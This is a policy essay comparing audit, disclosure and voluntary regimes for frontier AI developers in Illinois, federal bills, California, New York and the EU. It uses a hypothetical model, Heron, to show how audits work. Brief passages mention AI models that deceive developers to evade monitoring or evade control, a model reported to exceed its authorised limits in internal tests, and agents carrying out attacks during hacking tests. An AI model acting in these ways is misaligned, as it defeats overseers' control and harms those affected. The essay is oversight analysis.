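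They roughly estimate that audits would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. A $1 million audit every year would add about 0.3% to the AI spending of a company that spends $1 billion on AI over three years. Finding skilled auditors and freeing up staff to answer their questions may be harder than funding the audits.

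The levels rank audits by effort and access but don't include error rates. There have been too few audits to say how often a level 1 audit misses something that a level 2 audit would catch. More access should reveal more, but a buyer or regulator can't yet use an audit's level to estimate how likely the auditor is to be right.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose Heron's developer claims to have the risk of stolen weights under control. An auditor can't check this until the developer defines "under control". So the developer specifies that at most 40 employees can access the weights, that two managers must approve every copy, and that these measures would stop a criminal gang, though perhaps not a foreign intelligence service.

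In a level 1 audit, the auditor learns almost nothing about the claim by questioning Heron, because its answers don't reveal where its weights are or who can copy them. She reads the security policy and the list of senior staff, talks to the head of security, and receives a signed statement that the rules are in force. If the policy requires two approvals and the request form has room for only one signature, she will notice. If everything agrees, she can report that she found nothing in the documents to contradict the claim, but she hasn't established that anyone follows the rules.

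A level 2 auditor has several months and probably brings in a security firm to try to break in. She compares the list of people who should have access with the accounts that have it, and finds 49 accounts, nine of which belong to former employees. She picks 30 recorded copies of the weights and checks whether each has both approvals. She reads reports of earlier break-ins and asks researchers, without their managers present, whether they ever skip the procedure when a deadline is close. She can then report that the approval rule worked in the cases she sampled and that the limit of 40 failed.

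The auditor could still be wrong about the company as a whole. A researcher may have left a copy of the model on a server that she didn't sample, or a manager may have removed the awkward entries before she saw the log. She also can't say much about whether the developer could stop foreign intelligence services, because it never claimed it could. Whether it should be able to stop them is a separate question that depends on who sets the standard.

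### The Illinois Act

Illinois was the first American state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement still met resistance, and PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* mentions TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, in its account of the pushback.

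The duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 1 January 2028 each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten matters, including dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

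The developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first reaches the threshold, whichever is later. The auditor needs experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require her to read them on its premises, or forbid her to copy or remove them. The provision mentions materials but not staff interviews or direct tests of models. An auditor could argue that she needs interviews because her report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, but the company could dispute this.

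The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material departures, and recommend improvements. The assessment of internal controls must cover the senior people in charge of the framework and whether the company has given them real authority. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the information she reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

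The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Those officials can ask for more, but the developer may still withhold anything the law lets it redact. State officials may therefore have to enforce the law without seeing the most sensitive findings, which are also likely to be the most important.

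The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. A developer can incur a penalty by failing to hire an auditor, making false statements about its framework, or violating the framework. The maximum for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a level 2 audit costs, so a large company has little financial reason to comply. The embarrassment of being the only developer without a report may be a stronger incentive.

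The Act doesn't specify how much assurance the audit must provide. It refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no set of criteria for frontier AI that is both widely accepted and detailed enough. One company could therefore buy something close to a level 1 audit while its rival pays for level 2, and both could publish reports under the same law. Yearly audits are also too infrequent for findings that can expire in weeks. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring developers to send the state agency summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

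### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would require two separate checks. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026. Lori Trahan was reworking the bill in November, so the details here are from the July version.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. This audit closely resembles the Illinois one, but gives the auditor a clearer right of access to records, staff and systems. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses, to judge whether its framework and practices are good enough.

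| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Matter to judge | Compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the developer's own framework | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether the framework and practices reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |
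| Report | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What officials see | Redacted report | Text inconsistent | Full report |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The inconsistency in the table comes from two clauses. One gives officials access to a redacted compliance report, while the other requires the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. A revised bill could easily fix this.

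The adequacy assessment comes closer to the continuous review that Brundage and colleagues want. The verifier sends each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the problems, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must report again within seven days. The department can also order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a major change to a model. These rules cover internal use as well as public release.

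A bad report wouldn't by itself stop a release. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This would rule out a repeat of the Fable 5 suspension if the government cited catastrophic risk, though it could still cite a different reason.

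The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and the summary lists the Illinois Act among its targets. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, says the aim is to replace a patchwork of state rules with a uniform national standard. The Illinois Act would let developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law included independent audits.

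Both the Act and the bill select companies partly by revenue, so a company that trained a very capable model, kept it for research and sold nothing would not have to be audited under either, unless it belonged to a larger group with enough revenue. A test before public release would miss that model too. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritize outside customers.

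### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework to protect the weights with passwords and to review that protection once a year. Its rival promises two approvals for every copy, constant monitoring and a security drill every quarter, but misses one drill. An auditor who checks only compliance will give Heron's developer a clean report and record the missed drill against the rival, even though the rival's weights are much safer.

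Critics of compliance audits worry that companies will promise less if a broken promise leads to a bad report and perhaps a fine. Illinois strengthens this incentive by making it unlawful for a company to breach its own framework. But in February 2026, before any American law required an audit, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so companies can evidently retreat from promises without this incentive.

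Publicity offers some protection. Under the Illinois Act, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so customers and journalists can compare it with the old one. But this protection depends on outsiders understanding the change and caring about it, and it doesn't help if the framework was weak from the start.

A stronger answer is a minimum standard that the company doesn't write. Illinois requires the framework to address the ten listed matters, so a company can't leave out the theft of weights. But the Act sets no level of protection, so a developer can describe a poor approach to each of the ten. The FRONTIER Act would go further by making the Commerce Department issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. How much this helps would depend on whether the requirements are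 specific enough for an auditor to test, such as a rule that no single employee may copy the weights. If the department only required every framework to contain a section on security, a developer could still describe poor security.

Minimum standards also have a weakness, because companies may do only what the text requires. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and to consider regulations and good industry practice as well as the company's promises. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would similarly judge whether the safeguards are good enough, even if the company has kept all its promises.

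That is the right question, but it is much harder to answer. Two competent auditors can agree on how many accounts have access to Heron's weights, but they may well disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the science that would settle the matter is immature, as Carpenter and Ezell found when they considered approval. A developer that expects disagreement will look for the more lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that loose standards let companies shop for a favourable opinion, while rigid ones encourage box-ticking. They propose a non-profit body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, under standards that the government approves.

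The definition of "acceptable" in the July text is also open to criticism. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, weighing the size and probability of both. Suppose Heron would bring benefits worth $50 billion and carry a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. Many people would still refuse a 1% chance of such a disaster, particularly if the developer's customers receive most of the benefits and everyone shares the danger. A verifier would also have to forecast economic benefits, which experts in biological weapons are not specially trained to do. The Commerce Department could issue stricter rules for assessments, but it would have to work within this definition.

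Compliance audits are still useful because they can show that a company's public statements are false, and an adequacy assessment that relies on false statements will fail. Auditors should therefore establish what a company does before judging whether it is enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the largest developers would undergo both assessments. A company with $3 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI spending over three years would undergo only a compliance audit, so the adequacy of its practices would depend almost entirely on the government's minimum requirements.

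### The company's own auditors

Many large companies have an internal audit team that checks whether other departments follow the company's rules. Brundage and colleagues accept that such teams have some independence from the people who build the products, but don't think this is enough to reassure outsiders, because the auditors and the people they check have the same employer.

An internal team can nevertheless make an outside audit better and cheaper. The outside auditor of Heron's developer might visit for three months a year, while internal auditors are there for the other nine. They could compare the list of approved staff with the live accounts every month and remove a former employee's access within weeks, whereas a yearly audit might leave it open for most of a year. They could also preserve logs that the system would otherwise delete after 60 days, so that the outside auditor can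 examine them. After she leaves, they could check whether managers carry out her recommendations.

An independent auditor shouldn't simply accept the internal team's results. If the team has made twelve monthly checks, she might choose three without warning and repeat them from the original records. If all three match the team's results, she can spend more of her time on areas that nobody has examined. If one doesn't, she should stop relying on the other nine and find out whether carelessness or pressure from above caused the discrepancy.

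The internal audit team's usefulness depends heavily on who controls it. Internal auditors who answer to the head of product have good reason to keep quiet about a problem that would delay Heron's launch. If they report to the board, and the board sets their budget and pay, they can raise the problem with less fear and give the outside auditor their findings without asking the product team's permission. The Illinois Act doesn't require an internal audit team, but an auditor who must assess internal controls in detail would have good grounds to ask whether the company has one and whether anyone acts on its findings.

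## The case for self-assessment that a regulator can check

Approval regimes and company-wide audits both rely on outsiders to judge the developer. Another group of lawmakers and researchers would let developers keep assessing their own models, but require them to publish their methods and main findings and report serious incidents. Officials would check what developers publish and punish false statements and broken promises. California, New York and the European Union have based their laws on this approach. In the United States and Europe, it is the only one of the three already in force.

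### The evidence dilemma

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. Its critics objected to new liability for harm caused by AI and to a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Newsom asked a group of academics what the state should do instead, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its authors include Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

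*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie follow-up, centres its case on the "evidence dilemma" that the report describes. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work. If they wait for better evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A duty to disclose is supposed to ease the dilemma, because it doesn't commit the state to a particular test and it produces the information lawmakers need to write better rules.

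The EU has already seen signs of the first danger. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed. By July 2025, the experts who drafted the EU's safety code were warning that the threshold could cover hundreds within a few years, although they had written the code for perhaps 5 to 15 companies.

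Supporters also argue that developers know their own models best. The people who trained Heron know what data they used and where the model behaved oddly during training, while an official who prescribes a test may well choose an outdated one. There is also no settled standard to prescribe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, says that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. If so, a legal pass mark could give false confidence.

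But if nobody knows the right standard, neither does the developer, so letting it choose makes sense only if somebody else can discover its mistakes. The California report's motto, "trust but verify", reflects this, and the approach depends heavily on how much verification the laws provide.

### What California requires

The Illinois Act is modeled on SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, and takes its definition of a large developer from it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control.

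Heron's developer must publish a safety framework that covers much the same ten matters as one in Illinois. The Act lets the developer set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer could lawfully decide that Heron is dangerous if the model raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen by a tenth, or only if it doubles that chance. But the developer must then follow its own framework.

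The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases Heron. Any frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large one must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did. Because the report may come out with the model, officials may have no chance to read it before the release.

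As in Illinois, the developer also sends the state regular summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use. California's Office of Emergency Services receives them in confidence.

The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of Heron's weights counts only if it results in death, bodily injury or a catastrophe of the kind the Act describes. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. The serious attacks that AI agents carried out in 2026 while developers were testing their hacking skills might therefore not qualify. *Trust but Verify* lists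 better information on serious incidents among the things California still needs.

Employees are the state's other source of information. A developer may not punish safety staff for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the Act, provided they have reasonable cause to believe it. An employee who sues over her dismissal need only show that her disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. These protections cover only staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer outside that group who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general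 whistleblower law.

SB 53 contains little about verification by the state. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. No section lets officials test a model, inspect a company or demand the full assessment behind a published summary. A developer that redacts a document must keep the original for five years, so the attorney general could at least seek it in a lawsuit.

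Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the statute supports its reading. *Trust but Verify* describes the approach as one that empowers government bodies to check companies' claims, which overstates what SB 53 does on its own.

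SB 53 leaves out part of the report's "verify" half. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes that the academics supported a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, whom companies can otherwise threaten with a ban, but the statute contains none. In September 2026, California added laws on standards for verification organisations and a registry of evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, a group of experts was due to advise in November on what counts as an adequate audit and whether to place evaluators inside the companies.

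### New York's additions

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantially rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows SB 53 almost clause by clause, with the same ten matters and the same release report. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

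The differences mostly give officials more information, funding and authority. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the law. The office can also write rules, including extra reporting duties, so it could ask for fuller information after an incident without a new statute.

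Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the Act doesn't provide for the office to reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence.

New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. This gap matters less because many frontier developers are headquartered in California, and their safety staff there can use SB 53's whistleblower protections. The law firm considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, though only Illinois requires an audit.

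### The European version

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to reduce the risks they find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the Act is vague about how to do this. A Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

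Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a developer defines measurable tiers of risk and explains which ones it considers acceptable, with a margin for error. It may put a model on the market only if the model's risks are acceptable by those criteria. This goes further than the American state laws, which don't require a framework to contain such a rule, but the developer still writes and applies the criteria.

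The Code also expects outsiders to evaluate the model. They should get enough computing power, access to the version with the fewest safeguards if one exists, and enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 working days. The developer can skip outside evaluation in two situations.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Suppose Heron's developer makes a smaller version, Heron Lite. The developer doesn't need an outside evaluation if Heron Lite scores no higher than Heron on tests of general and dangerous abilities, creates no new route to harm, and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. Heron must also have been through the full process, or have been on sale before the Code appeared. A company's most capable new model will seldom qualify, since it will usually beat its predecessor on those tests.

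The other exemption applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It must search early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 working days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Experienced evaluators are so scarce that some searches will fail despite a sincere effort by the developer, but a developer could also offer such unattractive terms that nobody applies. The developer has to justify the exemption to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the Code doesn't require it to wait for the office's agreement.

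The developer puts the justification in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion no longer hold. It includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update every six months.

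The developer can launch without hearing back, so none of this amounts to approval. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers that no American state has. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

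It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power to evaluate a model itself. Four months is a short time to choose a model, obtain access, test it and reach a finding that would survive a legal challenge. Europe therefore has hardly any results yet, although its design is more complete than California's.

| | California | New York | EU, for companies that sign the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of a new model's risks | Public summary by release | Public summary by release | Detailed report to the AI Office, at release or shortly after |
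| Outside evaluation before release | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Expected, with two exemptions |
| Power to test the model | None in the Act | None in the Act | The AI Office may evaluate it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

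### Checking a claim without repeating the work

Heron's developer reports that it ran a trial with novices and that the model's help stayed below the company's threshold for danger. If the company promised in its framework to run a trial with 60 people and its summary describes one with 20, a Californian official has evidence of a breach from public documents alone. But she can't tell whether the company ran three trials and reported the most reassuring one.

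The AI Office can go further. A biologist there could read the random samples and notice that the graders had marked correct answers as wrong, or that the testers' questions were too clumsy to reveal what the model could do. She could ask for more samples. She still wouldn't see a trial that the company had left out, unless an employee mentioned it or the office ran its own trial.

Supporters reply that a regulator needn't check every claim to make lying risky. Suppose a developer's report makes 20 claims, three of them false, and an official picks five at random to check thoroughly. She has about a 60% chance of finding at least one false claim. If she has time to check only two, the chance falls to 28%. Tax authorities work in much the same way. They leave most returns unexamined, yet most people file roughly honest ones.

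The arithmetic assumes that the official can get the records and recognise a false claim. SB 53 gives her no right to the records. The arithmetic also assumes that the penalty is large enough to deter, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company above SB 53's $500 million threshold. The European powers and fines come much closer to meeting both conditions. Random checks wouldn't catch an omission in either place, because a trial that the developer never mentions isn't among the 20 claims.

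Expertise is the harder problem for the EU. When the Code appeared, the experts who had led its drafting said that the AI Office had excellent people but far too few, and that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They pointed to UK AISI, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by hiring much faster and paying more than government normally does. UK AISI's example suggests that a public body can employ people capable of checking these claims, though it took political will and money.

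Outside evaluators can make up for some of the shortage. Under the Code, they can tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received, which makes it harder for a developer to exaggerate how freely they worked. After release, the developer must give a number of them free access for monitoring, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The Code's terms address that problem, but SB 53 has no equivalent terms.

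### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Under SB 53, a developer can still release a model it considers dangerous if its own framework allows this. Critics doubt that such a law will change much. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

Supporters reasonably argue that companies might change their conduct anyway. A company that must publish its threshold before it tests a model will find it awkward to raise the threshold afterwards. Managers may be reluctant to sign off on a risk summary that customers, journalists and future plaintiffs will read. SB 53 also lets the attorney general enforce promises that companies could once have ignored.

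The little evidence available doesn't settle the matter. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh, six months after SB 53 took effect. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last, while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. A ranking can't separate the effect of a law from everything else that changed in those months, and the European fines hadn't begun. Still, these results count against the expectation that disclosure alone would quickly improve the weakest companies.

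Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is awkward for supporters too, since it came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Under SB 53, as in Illinois, a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. It can also put its more ambitious promises in a separate document, where the duty to comply may not apply. The law did not hold Anthropic to its earlier promise, though supporters can fairly say that the public found out about the change and could argue over it.

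Their stronger reply is that SB 53 was never supposed to do everything. *Trust but Verify* calls it a critical first step and says that it shouldn't be the last word on American AI law. On this view, a disclosure law succeeds if it gives legislators the evidence for a better one, even if no developer behaves differently in the first year. (Two people connected with the study have since joined frontier developers: Cuéllar, one of its writers, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI.)

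That argument should be judged by the information the law produces, and so far there is little of it. Illinois added its audit requirement in July 2026, before California had published any annual summary of incidents. Illinois legislators could read the developers' public reports, but they can't have relied on California's own findings.

The first of those summaries is due from January 2027. It will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers won't be able to tell whether one company had all the incidents or what its safety framework said. The law defines an incident so narrowly that there may be few to report. The detailed reports are exempt from California's public records law, although officials may pass them to the legislature. If officials don't, lawmakers will have to write the next rules from much the same material that companies, journalists and researchers already publish.

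## Objections to mandatory evaluations and audits

The three approaches described so far all impose legal duties on developers. Some critics want no mandate. President Trump prefers voluntary agreements, and R Street, a free-market think tank, complains in *AI Policy Contagion* that "heavy-handed" AI laws are spreading from state to state. Others want a different mandate, such as compulsory tests for discrimination or compulsory insurance. The two groups often share arguments, so someone who objects that audits favour large companies may want either to abolish the duty or to strengthen it.

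Not all sceptics of regulation belong to the first camp. The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that usually favours free markets. Yet in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey reviews the California, New York and Illinois laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. His reason supports disclosure more than it supports audits, because an auditor needs a standard to judge by, and more detailed standards go out of date sooner.

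### Whether voluntary arrangements are enough

The main American alternative to a mandate is Trump's executive order of June 2026. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. The partners get early access partly to help them protect critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted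 14.

The order is weaker than the common description of it as 30 days of testing before public release. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be long before the public does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three would be within the scheme. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but Congress could still legislate for it.

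The White House Accord of September 2026 covers more of what an audit law would. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The companies and the White House have not yet settled who will pay the evaluators, how much the evaluators may see or whom they will report to.

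The best evidence for the voluntary approach is OpenAI's decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision shows that a developer's own tests can stop a launch without an official order, even when delaying a flagship model costs the company a great deal.

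OpenAI's decision to hold back a model doesn't show how often companies do so. Outsiders tend to hear about the models a company holds back, and seldom about those that produced similar results and went on sale anyway. OpenAI was also already subject to regulation when it made the decision. California required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and European fines had been possible since August.

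The usual reply is that all three examples depend on the developer's continued consent. A company can decline to submit its next model, let its contract with an evaluator lapse, or interpret its test results more leniently when a rival is ahead. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) wrote that a regime that depends on which chief executive is in charge "is not a safety regime". She wrote this before the order, about Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which many people regarded as responsible.

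A dispute at OpenAI in October illustrates the problem. The company said it had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It is unclear from CNBC's account who is right. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides what its staff may tell an evaluator, and an evaluator who disagrees with those limits can only complain or leave. With a statutory right of access, the evaluator could challenge them legally.

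The executive order's voluntary framework may also be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses to participate risks its reputation and attention from national security officials, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Around the time of the Fable 5 suspension, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model too. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

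If that is right, the choice is partly between pressure under published rules and pressure under unpublished ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) also signed, asked the White House to release the framework it had designed under the order. Until the White House does, supporters of the voluntary approach can't easily show that it works.

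SB 813, one of California's new laws on auditing, creates government-approved auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that if someone later sues a developer for harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for an audit if they fear lawsuits, but very little reason if they think victims could never prove their case.

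### Who pays, and who gains

A mandate may also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain from competition. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily afford and start-ups can't. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* calls mandatory audits "a textbook regulatory moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out. Critics also argue that large companies will gain influence over whoever enforces the rules, which political scientists call regulatory capture.

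CDT, a civil liberties group, shares some of these worries but still supports outside checks. A paper it published in September 2026 warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who co-wrote the paper and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, wants the checks to come with other tools that can make a company act on the findings.

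The standard reply on costs is to exempt smaller companies. A young laboratory with $60 million in yearly revenue that has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years would be exempt from the Illinois audit, which starts at $500 million in revenue, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to have a compliance audit. If the audit costs $1 million, the laboratory would pay 1.7% of its revenue, while a company with revenue of $8 billion would pay about 0.01%. Relative to revenue, the burden on the smaller company is more than a hundred times heavier, as the critics say. But the laboratory spends an average of $400 million a year on AI, so the audit would add only 0.25% to that spending. The fee alone is unlikely to keep such a company out of the market, though staff time and delays could hurt it more.

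A start-up that trains no frontier model wouldn't have to hire an auditor under either measure, but the rules could still affect it. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobbying group Engine, objects that a standard built around the largest models also affects companies that build products on them. If a developer delays Heron by two months or raises its price to cover compliance, every business that relies on Heron waits or pays more. That would harm those businesses, though they would also suffer if the developer had to withdraw Heron because it was unsafe.

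A fixed training-compute threshold can miss a small, efficiently trained model that is dangerous, and it covers more models every year as chips improve. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test exempts many of these models' developers from the stricter duties, but a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. Lawmakers who want to spare start-ups have to accept some gap like this or pay for audits of small developers whose models are unusually capable.

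Exempting small companies also does nothing about a shortage of auditors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes a hypothetical city where only three firms are qualified to inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. It acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act reserves licensed verifiers for the very largest developers and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the market for verifiers every year. The objection is stronger against a regime that requires approval before release, because a late report under the FRONTIER Act presumably wouldn't delay a release.

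The same distinction matters for regulatory capture. Townhall's best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major American airline. Established airlines gained a great deal when the board refused to let competitors into the market. An official who can only demand a report has much less to offer an established company. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to oppose a broad veto over releases, but a weaker reason to oppose audits or disclosure. Companies can capture a voluntary scheme even more easily, since they help write it and can leave when they dislike it.

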